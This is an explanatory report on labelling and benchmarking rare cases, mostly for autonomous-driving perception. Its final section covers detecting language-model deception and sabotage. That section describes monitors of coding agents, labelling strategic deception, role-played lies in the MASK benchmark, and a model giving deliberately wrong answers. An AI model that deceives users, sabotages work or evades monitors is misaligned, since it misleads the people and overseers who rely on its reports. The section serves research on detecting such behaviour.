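The detector trained on model labels learned nothing about riders or motorcycles. Rarity cannot fully explain this, because buses and bicycles are also among the five least common classes and were affected far less. The data set names the two failed classes "rider" and "motor", and Griffin and colleagues suggest that more descriptive names would help. Similarly, *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) traces many false labels to category names that do not match the intended objects. It also reports that models trained on machine-generated tags typically reach about 90% of the performance of those trained on human tags, but that average could easily hide a class that fails completely.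 Renaming a class takes seconds, but a team needs some human labels to find out which classes need new names.

Newer models do better, though not in the worst conditions. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested Meta's SAM3 on 750 images they had labelled by hand, covering 25 combinations of road, weather and light. SAM3 averaged 56 out of 100, but 27 on unlit highways. They then used SAM3 to label the rest of their images and trained a smaller detector on those labels. The detector's average score rose from 34 to 50.

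Gohari and colleagues were right to test on human labels, since a detector tested on SAM3's labels would have scored higher for copying SAM3's mistakes. But the test images came from the same drives as the training images, with frames only half a second apart, so the detector may have trained on nearly identical views. The experiment also did not include a detector trained on human labels for those drives, so it shows that SAM3's labels are much better than no extra labels, but not how they compare with human ones.

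### People checking a model's labels

Many teams combine the two approaches by having people correct a model's labels. The builders of the KITScenes driving data set did this for traffic signs, according to *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026), but drew road maps by hand because reliable automatic methods did not exist. The annotation work still took 10,000 hours, or about 160 per square kilometre, according to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

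The model should preferably propose too many objects, because deleting a false outline is much easier than noticing that an object has none. In the most crowded scene of *IndoorCrowd* (2026), SAM3 drew 3,596 outlines for 2,128 people. It found about 88% of the people, and nearly half its outlines were wrong. A corrector would have to delete about 1,700 false outlines but search for only about 250 missing people.

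People also check the wrong labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to correct a model's bounding boxes on driving images. Without guidance, participants mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the most uncertain ones largely untouched. When the interface coloured uncertain boxes red, participants focused more on those boxes. The average overlap with the correct boxes rose from 88.3% to 89.0%, and the work went 7% faster.

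That is a small gain, and the method can only colour boxes that already exist. If the model has missed a pedestrian, the interface may make the reviewer less likely to notice by drawing attention elsewhere. A safety team should measure this effect, since Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues did not.

### Gaps in the instructions

Careful annotators will still disagree if their instructions don't tell them whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Automatic naming has the same problem. Embacher and colleagues criticise an auto-labelled data set that contains "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" as separate classes. A detector tested against those labels could recognise every cone and still fail because it chose a different name.

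Projects often fill such gaps by training their annotators in person. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that the need for this training shows that the written guidelines are deficient. A language model cannot learn from a supervisor's feedback over several weeks as a new employee does, so its users have to write down the missing rules. This takes extra work, but the added rules also help human annotators.

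*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool that helps find rules missing from labelling instructions. An expert supplies draft instructions and 500 to 1,000 texts. A language model labels each text, gives a confidence score and, where the score is low, writes a rule for handling the difficulty. Software groups similar difficulties, and a second model writes a more general rule for each group and merges overlapping rules. The expert accepts, edits or rejects the proposed rules, and the first model labels all the texts again.

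Ten people tried the tool, including five who had co-authored the paper. Nine said it might reveal edge cases they had not known about, but four worried that it would miss others. In a separate check, three participants judged that the proposed descriptions fitted 33 of 41 sampled texts. With the revised instructions, the model's F1 score for hate speech rose from 0.21 to 0.25. For positive emotions it rose from 0.03 to 0.33, because the model had previously missed almost every emotion that the instructions did not name.

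The better instructions helped, but an F1 of 0.33 is far too low for unattended labelling. The tool is more useful for editing instructions than for labelling. It misses confident mistakes, as selecting images by uncertainty does, so the expert should also check a random sample of the confident labels.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800 now covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2025) proposes a way to apply it. The paper turns general properties, such as completeness, into measurable requirements, and links each requirement to a safety goal and to evidence that the data meet it. For example, instead of asking annotators to "label pedestrians accurately", a team might require them to miss fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians within 80 metres, including people who are sitting or partly hidden.

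Abbaspour and colleagues also describe a "data flywheel", a loop that resembles active learning but also sends wrong labels back for correction. The loop corrects only errors that somebody notices, so meeting a requirement about missed pedestrians also means paying people to recheck scenes that look fine.

### Errors in the answer key

Published test sets contain labelling errors, although researchers often treat their labels as the truth. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) checked ten widely used test sets by having an algorithm flag suspicious labels and people review them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher because reviewers did not examine labels the algorithm did not flag. Correcting the errors left the ranking of models unchanged, which is reassuring for choosing between models but less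 so for finding out whether a model fails once in 1,000 times.

Driving data can be worse. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues relabelled 97 images from KITTI, a standard driving data set, and the number of boxes rose from 566 to 955. The original instructions may have excluded some of the added objects, but the original boxes were also imprecise. They overlapped the corrected ones by 84.7% on average, compared with 86.9% for a detector's boxes. Sakaridis and colleagues say the pixel labels in BDD100K, another driving data set, contain severe errors for images taken in bad conditions, because its makers labelled those images like ordinary ones.

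Labelling errors matter most in rare classes. Suppose a test set has 9,900 ordinary clips and 100 hazards, and a detector misses 5% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the ordinary clips. If annotators mislabel 1% of each group at random, they will label one hazard as ordinary and 99 ordinary clips as hazards.

The "hazard" group now contains 198 clips, half of them harmless. The detector correctly raises no alarm on nearly all the harmless ones, but the test counts each of these as a miss. The measured miss rate is therefore 52%, over ten times the true rate. The measured false-alarm rate barely changes, because the "ordinary" group contains only one hazard among 9,800 clips.

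An overall accuracy target will not prevent this. Embacher and colleagues required their annotation company to label more than 98% of each batch correctly, and checked a random tenth of the data. But a class that appears in fewer than 50 of 345,000 images could lose all its labels and barely change the overall accuracy. They therefore also told annotators to concentrate on finding every rare object, and had each image reviewed at least twice.

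Random errors like those in the example are fairly easy to fix. The detector and the labels disagree on only about 200 clips, so people can re-examine those and leave the other 9,800 alone. This fails when the detector and the labels make the same mistakes. Suppose the detector misses five of 100 hazards, and an auto-labeller misses four of the same five. The test will show one miss in 96 hazards, a miss rate of about 1% instead of the true 5%. Nobody will re-examine the other four because the detector and the labels agree on them.

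### Two chains that share a weakness

Silva Neto and colleagues doubted that safety-critical applications could rely on a single labelling chain. The obvious remedy is to add a second, independent chain and send every disagreement to an expert. If each chain misses 4% of hazards and their misses are independent, only 0.16% of hazards will get past both.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, because some hazards are hard for everybody to see. Suppose 5% of hazards are hard to see, and each chain misses half of those and 1.6% of the rest. Each chain still misses about 4% of all hazards. But a quarter of the hard hazards get past both chains, and these alone make up 1.25% of all hazards.

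| | Independent misses | 5% of hazards are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Each chain misses | 4% | 4% |
| The chains disagree on | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Both chains miss | 0.16% | 1.3% |

The second column is eight times worse on the measure that matters, but its chains disagree less often, so a manager who judged quality by annotator agreement would prefer it.

Statistical estimates can mislead in the same way. If misses are independent, a team can estimate how many hazards both chains missed by taking the number that only the first chain found, multiplying it by the number that only the second found, and dividing by the number that both found. With 10,000 hazards in the second column, each chain would find about 275 that the other missed, and both would find about 9,320. The formula would then give an estimate of eight hazards missed by both chains, when the true number is about 127.

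A third chain of the same kind would reduce the joint misses only to about 0.6%. Giving the second chain different evidence works much better. If its annotators can see later frames, laser data or the same street in daylight, and it therefore misses only 5% of the hard hazards, the joint misses fall to 0.15%. This is the best argument for the expensive second pass that Sakaridis and colleagues used. By the same reasoning, a second remote worker in Austin would have needed a better view of the school bus than the first.

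The 5% and 50% figures are invented, and a team would need to measure its own. It can plant hazards whose correct labels are known from other evidence, such as a staged recording with a dummy tracked by satellite positioning, and count how often both chains miss them. Simulated scenes come with correct labels and would be cheaper to plant, but annotators may find them easier or harder to label than real ones.

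### Matching the labels to their use

For training, auto-labels are usually good enough. With a tenth of the human labels, Qi and colleagues came within 1.2 points of the score from full human labelling. The exceptions are classes that the automatic method misses, such as the riders and motorcycles in Griffin and colleagues' experiment. A team should label a small sample of every class by hand to find out which ones the automatic method labels badly, and spend its annotators' time on those. Rules are worth trying when experts can describe a hazard more easily than they can label thousands of examples, as long as the rules do not all depend on one detector.

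Labels for comparing versions of a model need more care. If a team trained one version on SAM3's labels and another on human labels, a validation set labelled by SAM3 would favour the first. Human-corrected auto-labels are a reasonable compromise if the labelling model proposes too many objects and the reviewers also search for missing ones.

Hazard labels need to be most accurate when they are used to choose the threshold at which a car brakes. If a team sets the threshold at the lowest score among its labelled hazards, a single empty road labelled "pedestrian" can lower it almost to zero, and the car will brake constantly. A missing label can be more dangerous, because the overlooked pedestrian may be the one the detector scored lowest, and the threshold would then be too high for the car to brake for them. People should check every hazard in the set used to choose the threshold, and search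 a random sample of the scenes labelled as having none.

The test set needs two human labelling processes that use different evidence, and the labellers in both should not see the output of the model under test. Auto-labels can still contribute through prediction-powered inference, but this method uses the human labels to correct its estimates, so errors in those labels carry over into the correction.

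Labelling need not take 4.6 hours per image. To test whether a detector overlooked a pedestrian, annotators need to record only that the pedestrian was there and roughly where, not an exact outline. For the 3,000 or so hazards needed to show a miss rate below one in 1,000, two five-minute passes per image would take 500 hours, compared with 13,800 hours for pixel-level labels at the rate that Brödermann and colleagues report. Most of the money saved should go on rechecking clips on which all the annotators agreed. By the 3/r rule, rechecking 300 of these clips without finding a mistake shows only that fewer than 1% are wrong, and 1% is ten times the miss rate the test is meant to rule out.

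## Building edge-case benchmarks: what each design gives up

A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with a scoring rule, which lets different groups run the same test on their systems. Its makers decide where the rare examples come from, who labels them and who may see the answers, and everyone who uses the benchmark inherits those decisions. Researchers who study unexpected objects on the road have made these decisions in very different ways.

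### Where the unusual objects come from

One way to collect edge cases is to put objects on a road and film them. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) drove a car with two cameras towards 37 kinds of obstacle, including a pallet, a football and a toy car, in 13 street settings. They recorded 112 video sequences and labelled every tenth frame, outlining the obstacles precisely and the clear road roughly.

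Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, cut cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them into street scenes from Cityscapes. They published 30 of these images and kept 1,000 hidden for testing. A method must score every pixel by how unfamiliar it is.

Edges, orientation or lighting direction can reveal that an object was pasted into an image. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore placed 3D models of unusual objects in a driving simulator and rendered each scene from scratch. Their data set, StreetHazards, has 1,500 test images containing 250 different objects, according to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022).

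*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses real photographs, divided into two tracks. One has 100 images from the web, in which unfamiliar objects of 26 kinds can appear anywhere in the picture. The other has 327 images of obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

Finally, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA* by searching driving data that other teams had already recorded. They took 1,057 scenes from about a million in a Chinese collection called ONCE and 443 from two smaller ones, and drew boxes around 5,937 objects.

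| Benchmark | Source of the objects | Test images | Labels | Best original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 1,068 | Outlines of obstacles | Covered about 40% of the average obstacle, with 3 false alarms per image |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into photographs | 1,000 | Every pixel, from the pasting | Average precision 62 |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | Every pixel, from the simulator | A very simple detector beat more elaborate ones |
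| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Web photographs | 100 | Every pixel, reviewed by at least three people | Average precision 86 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Photographed on roads | 327 | Road pixels, reviewed by at least three people | Average precision 85 |
| CODA | Found in driving data | 1,500 | Boxes, checked by two further people | Average recall 12.8% |

Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are correct as the threshold varies, with 100 a perfect score. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser standards for how closely a box must fit the object.

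These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that a method called ContMAV ranked first on three of SegmentMeIfYouCan's five measures. In 2025, Schmidt and colleagues reported an average precision of 66.6 on Lost and Found for a model called Prior2Former.

### Real or synthetic

In Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues ran the same methods on pasted objects and on real ones from a part of Lost and Found that they relabelled. The method with the highest average precision on pasted objects scored 62.1 on those and 4.3 on the real ones. The raw scores exaggerate the drop, because the real obstacles are tiny and random guessing scores only 0.3 on them, compared with 2.5 on the pasted ones. The method scored about 25 times as high as guessing on pasted objects and 14 times as high on real ones.

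The change in ranking is more worrying. The method that scored best on the real obstacles, at 34.3, ranked seventh of 11 on the pasted ones, so a team that had only the pasted images would have rejected it.

Blum and colleagues also built a test by pasting objects found on the web into images, and planned a new edition every three months. Between the March and June 2019 editions, they made the pasting more realistic, for instance by adding motion blur. The leading method's score fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while two other methods improved slightly. The objects also changed, but the leading method had probably been detecting traces of the pasting.

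Rendering a whole scene removes those traces but makes everything in the picture artificial. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore paired their rendered dataset, StreetHazards, with BDD-Anomaly, a set of real images in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains serve as the unknown objects. These objects are unknown only because the researchers removed them from the training data. Lost and Found has real obstacles on real roads, but it includes only the obstacles the team thought to bring.

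### Many images or careful labels

Video yields many test images with little effort, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The 1,068 test frames of Lost and Found come from only 61 sequences in five locations. Each of the 100 web photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan shows a different scene, so this smaller set is more varied, and it was small enough for several people to review every label.

Lost and Found originally labelled children and bicycles as anomalies, even though both appear in the Cityscapes images that researchers usually use to train their networks. A network that correctly recognised a child as a familiar kind of object would have lost points. Blum et al. and Chan et al. both removed these cases.

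Blum and colleagues labelled the buildings and other background in Lost and Found, so a false alarm on a house counts against a method. Chan and colleagues kept the original labels, which cover only the road and the obstacles. They ran the same methods on both versions, and one method scored 5.1 on the version with background labels and 57.1 on the version without them. The two sets of images come from the same recordings but are not identical. Ignoring the houses is reasonable for a car that is checking its path, but a score on Lost and Found means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

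Scoring by pixels also hides missed objects, because a large nearby obstacle contributes far more pixels than a small distant one. The best method on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan had an average precision of 85 but missed 136 of the 388 obstacles (35%), even under a rule that required an overlap of only a quarter. It also marked 151 regions where there was no obstacle.

Its false-alarm rate also makes it look more accurate than it is. With the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flagged only 0.8% of road pixels. But road fills 39% of the average image and obstacles fill 0.12%, so wrongly flagged pixels outnumber correctly flagged ones by nearly three to one.

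### Public or hidden answers

Lost and Found and CODA are public, so anybody can check the labels for mistakes or tune a method to the test. Blum and colleagues explain that such tuning is especially damaging here because, if both the ordinary images and the strange ones are public, a developer can train a network to tell the two collections apart. That network will score well but may be useless on any other strange object.

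They therefore asked researchers to submit programs and ran those programs themselves on the hidden images. They can also rerun old programs on each new edition of the web test, so methods from different years get scores on the same objects, including objects that nobody had collected when the older programs were written.

Chan and colleagues chose a cheaper arrangement in which they publish the images, withhold the labels, and score the answers that researchers submit. A determined team could label the 100 web photographs itself in 150 hours at the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, or faster if it outlined only the strange objects. Even honest competitors gradually adapt to a hidden test by keeping whatever changes raise their score, a risk that Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

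### Unusual objects or dangerous consequences

Fishyscapes pastes objects almost anywhere in an image to give nearly every pixel a similar chance of being anomalous. A bird above the rooftops therefore counts as much as a sofa in the lane with the same number of pixels. Lost and Found and the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan are closer to what matters to a driver, but neither distinguishes hitting a stuffed toy from hitting a tree stump.

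CODA comes closest to defining danger. An object qualifies only if it is unfamiliar and blocks, or is about to block, a path the car might take. Requiring unfamiliarity excludes familiar dangers, such as an ordinary cyclist on a narrow street. The rule also admits traffic cones and barriers, which make up most of the labelled objects, so a detector could improve its score considerably by learning to detect cones and still miss a dog or a loose tyre.

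Another reason to treat the 12.8% figure with care is that more than 90% of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the usual list of cars, pedestrians and so on. Li and colleagues accept that detectors trained only on common classes cannot be expected to find them. The detector that scored 12.8% had a recall of 27.5% on the common classes in CODA and 40.4% on its own data set, so the drop reflects both the limited list of classes it had learned and unfamiliar examples of those classes.

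CODA also does not penalise false alarms. Its labels cover only the hazardous objects, so a correct box around a parked car would otherwise count as a mistake. This favours detectors that draw many boxes. Among detectors trained on one data set, RetinaNet scored 11.9% with 86 boxes per image, while Cascade R-CNN scored 8.3% with 21. When Li and colleagues limited each detector to ten boxes, RetinaNet scored 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN 5.5%.

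Whether 86 boxes are too many depends on how the rest of the car uses them, and none of these benchmarks includes the rest of the car. WOD-E2E goes further than the others by scoring the path a model proposes. A whole-system test counts a perception error only if it affects the driving, and it can reveal cases where the car detects a pedestrian but still hits her. It is less helpful for identifying which part to repair. Component tests are cheaper and more specific, so it makes sense to run them first, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence about the whole car.

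### Fog on top of lost cargo

Most of these benchmarks test one difficulty at a time. Schmidt and colleagues define an edge case by its distance from the training data. They built a detector to measure that distance and used it to study two difficulties together.

Their detector works on whole images. A network trained on street scenes first converts an image into a grid of numbers, with many channels at each position. The detector averages each channel over the image, which leaves a single list of numbers, z. It does the same for every training image, finds the 50th nearest to the new one, z₍₅₀₎, and computes

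score = −‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖²

A very negative score means few training images resemble the new one. A second version fits a smooth probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to the training images and uses its density at z as the score. Averaging over the image works for detecting fog or darkness because they affect the whole image. A dog on the road would barely change the average, so Schmidt and colleagues use a separate network to look for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel.

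The test of the whole-image detector extended OpenOOD, an existing benchmark for image classifiers, with Cityscapes as the familiar data. The unfamiliar data were versions of Cityscapes with artificial fog or rain, the bad-weather images of ACDC, and driving scenes from two other collections, one of them Indian. The Gaussian version of the detector had an AUC above 99% on everything except fog, where it reached 84.5%. Averaging a network's pixel-by-pixel uncertainty was worse than guessing in seven of ten tests.

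Some of those scores above 99% may be too high, because the detector may partly be recognising the camera. ACDC and the two other collections differ from Cityscapes in their cameras as well as their weather or location. The artificial fog avoids this problem because it changes only the weather.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the detector's weakness in fog is not very serious, because the fog it misses is light and does little harm. This seems right on Cityscapes, but their evidence for a general relation between harm and detectability comes from only three levels of fog, which is very few for a correlation.

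They then added the same artificial fog to Lost and Found. The table shows how well two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, found the obstacles. "False alarms" is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. The last column shows how well the whole-image detector recognised the fog; guessing would score 50%.

| Fog | U3HS precision | U3HS false alarms | Prior2Former precision | Prior2Former false alarms | Fog detector's AUC |
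|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1% | 66.6 | 16.8% | – |
| Light | 51.7 | 45.4% | 67.6 | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| Medium | 49.6 | 43.8% | 68.2 | 15.3% | 70.3% |
| Dense | 50.1 | 40.8% | 69.6 | 17.6% | 88.2% |

The reassuring pattern from Cityscapes does not hold here. Light fog, which the detector could barely recognise, raised U3HS's false alarms more than dense fog did. A car that relied on this detector for fog warnings would often get none when its obstacle network performed worst. Fog hardly affected Prior2Former, whose precision rose slightly, perhaps because fog hides distant clutter that would otherwise cause false alarms.

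So the effect of combining two difficulties depends on the model, and a team cannot predict it from separate tests of fog and of lost cargo. Schmidt and colleagues left the labels unchanged when they added artificial fog, so a network may lose points for missing an obstacle that nobody could see through it. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark designed from the start to combine varied weather with many kinds of unusual object.

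Testing every combination of conditions requires many examples. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and 300 independent examples of each pair would add up to 13,500, not counting combinations of three or more conditions.

### Choosing examples because models fail on them

The surest way to make a benchmark hard is to keep only the examples that current models get wrong. ImageNet-A, a 2019 collection of photographs, includes only those that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified.

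Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025, used the same principle. Its organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This largely guaranteed that those models would score low at first. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026. Some of that rise must be real progress, but a later model would have scored higher just by making different mistakes from the models used to choose the questions.

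A test built from questions that particular models get wrong can be unfair to those models. Suppose models A, B and C each fail 5% of all questions, their failures are independent, and somebody builds a test from the questions that A or B gets wrong. A and B would each score about 49% on this test, while C, which played no part in the selection, would score 95%, although the three models are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the distortion smaller. How much smaller depends on how closely each new model resembles the ones used for the selection.

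CODA shows a milder version of this effect. Li and colleagues searched ONCE by using laser data to find every object near the car, then removing background and anything an existing detector recognised as a common object. People reviewed the remaining tenth of the scenes. The best detector's recall was 10.2% on this part of CODA and 12.8% overall, which implies about 20% on the parts assembled without the filter. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their filter, although the parts also differ in country and camera.

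Their filter has an advantage over Waymo's log search. If the detector misses a road worker in a yellow vest, the laser still registers something there, so the worker remains a candidate. But if the detector mistakes an animal for a person, the filter discards the animal. On hand-selected images, the filter found 64% of large unusual objects and 40% of medium-sized ones, even under a loose standard of overlap.

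### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies selection by failure to questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure had to look absurd. The first requirement is weak because the models make 20 attempts in total, so a question they get wrong only 3% of the time has a 46% chance of meeting it.

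The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated attempt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest models could nearly always find the right answer if allowed several tries, but the lowest score on the stricter measure was 18.6%.

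With four attempts at each variant, passing a family takes 16 correct answers. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would pass only 61% of families. The leading models pass many more, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. Concentrated weaknesses are easier to find and repair than random errors. Because one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a family, failing 14% of families does not mean a 14% error rate.

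For a machine that performs the same task all day, consistency matters more than success on a single try. A car that recognises a particular stop sign on 97 mornings out of 100 has a serious problem, and a test that shows the car the sign only once will probably miss that problem.

Selecting questions based on models' mistakes may have tilted the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel of five and OpenAI had one, so the panel had more chances to pick up weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports the top score, 92.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which may simply be the most consistent model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require questions chosen without reference to any model's mistakes.

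*HumanSightBench* (2026) takes that approach with 2,876 questions about images, covering tasks chosen because people find them easy. It argues that a benchmark should establish that people find its tasks easy "independently of model performance". Model failures then show where the weaknesses are, but they play no part in choosing the questions.

Neither approach measures how often a model fails in use. Correcting a skewed sample by reweighting requires knowing each example's chance of selection, and questions that people invented have no such probability. A model that fails 3% of Humanity's First Exam probably fails a smaller share of the simple questions people ask it every day, but the benchmark cannot show how much smaller.

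### What 100 examples can show

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 examples right, and the examples are a random sample of one kind of hazard. The 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 83% to 94%. If its true score is near 50%, the margin is about ten points either way.

Comparing two models on the same examples helps, because only the examples on which they disagree matter. Suppose one model scores 90 and another 85, and they disagree on 11 examples, of which the first gets eight right and the second gets three. Two equally good models would split 11 disagreements at least this unevenly about 23% of the time, so the five-point lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

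A perfect score on 100 hazards rules out only failure rates above about 3%, by the 3/r rule. A model that fails on 3% of these hazards would still get all 100 right about one time in 21. If the hazard is a person on the road, a car with that failure rate is far from safe.

Near-duplicates also reduce the number of independent trials. A detector with a perfect record on the 1,068 test frames of Lost and Found would seem to have a failure rate below 0.3%. But if it tends to succeed or fail on a whole sequence at once, there are effectively only 61 trials, and the upper limit is 4.8%. Humanity's First Exam correctly accounts for this by resampling whole families instead of single questions to calculate confidence intervals (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). With 136 families, an average such as 85.8% has a margin of error of roughly six points.

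All of this assumes a random sample, but these benchmarks use deliberately chosen examples, so the intervals describe how a model would do on more examples chosen in the same way. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment", and the same is true of the other benchmarks.

### Why the tests are still worth building

A benchmark can show that a system is unsafe even if it cannot show that the system is safe. If a detector misses a third of the obstacles in a few hundred photographs, its makers have learned something important with little effort and without anyone driving towards a real obstacle at speed. This holds even if the selection is biased, because a mistake on a fair, correctly labelled example is a real mistake however the example was found.

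In Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues showed that a standard network's uncertainty is a poor guide to unfamiliar objects. The network confidently labelled a tiger as a person, and looking for pixels where it was unsure gave an average precision of 1.8 on real obstacles, against 0.3 for guessing. A developer who had planned to rely on the network's confidence could have learned from a few hundred images that the plan would not work.

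Benchmarks can also show developers which weaknesses to work on. In Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text. A developer can reasonably focus on improving perception, though the exact percentage depends on the mix of questions.

Comparing models requires more caution, for the reasons above, but a shared test is still better than letting every developer report results on its own data. The fall detectors that scored 100% in their makers' tests show how misleading such results can be. Unlike a small lead on 100 examples, a large lead on a benchmark whose examples were selected without using either model is good evidence that one model is better.

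Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas reports that the winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam. This will keep the exam difficult, but each new edition will be biased against whichever models the contestants used. Adding some questions that nobody had tried on a model, and reporting the scores on those separately, would compare models more fairly with little extra effort.

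## Language models: the shortage of dangerous examples

A language model can fail dangerously by lying to its users or deliberately sabotaging its work. Developers want a detector that flags such behaviour using the model's answers, its written reasoning or the activity inside its network. To validate a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Serious examples from real use are scarce. Before the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI had a monitor review tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to AINews, the monitor found no scheming, sabotage or deliberate underperformance.

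Language-model examples are also harder to label than driving examples. A camera on a school bus can show that a car passed the bus illegally, whatever the car's software was computing. But whether a model's false statement is a lie depends on what the model was trying to do, which nobody can observe directly.

### Labelling an intention

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They attribute beliefs and goals to a model only insofar as this helps predict its behaviour.

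Much apparent deception could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a habit more than a plan. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice isn't necessarily trying to make them believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the other party seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes, so labelling a single example can require an experiment.

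Role-play is another source of doubt. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and is hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described its posture and expression, as a novelist would. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model treated the situation as real. When they asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt most probably had, it very often answered "AI safety researcher".

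A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity. By contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was an error rather than a lie.

Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, received a prompt stating that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon. It often picked a wrong answer and immediately explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. A rule that labels every deliberately wrong answer "deceptive" would apply to these answers, even though the model disclosed what it was doing.

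### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems, and think that most are useful but none is sufficient.

Researchers could label known falsehoods and ignore intent. Such falsehoods are much easier to obtain, but the label still depends on what the model believes, and it's unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as one.

Labellers could rely on the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But they will then label as honest every deception that the model does not write out. A test built from these labels cannot distinguish a detector that recognises deception from one that only recognises written admissions of it.

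Researchers could train a model to hold a particular false belief, or to lie. But checking whether the model holds the implanted belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief, and training often fails to implant implausible beliefs. A model trained to lie may have learned only to give false answers automatically.

Studying agents in realistic work lets researchers see when an agent's actions contradict its statements. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations for suspicious behaviour.

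Finally, researchers could validate a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues argue that without genuine examples nobody can check whether it does, though they don't claim that it will fail. Researchers have reason to want that check, because the fall detectors that worked on staged falls missed real ones.

This is a persuasive argument against claiming that anyone has validated a detector of strategic deception, but it is less of an obstacle to detecting specific behaviour. A reviewer can tell from a log that an agent used a password nobody gave it, without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting such behaviour is a useful and easier goal, though success would be weak evidence about a model that plans to mislead its developers.

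### Forecasting from the worst queries

Even when a dangerous behaviour is easy to label, it may be too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by extracting more information from each query. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still have a small chance p of producing a dangerous answer when repeated. They call p the elicitation probability.

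They measure p for every query in a small sample and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. If the tail of the distribution has a shape that is common in the theory of extreme values, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

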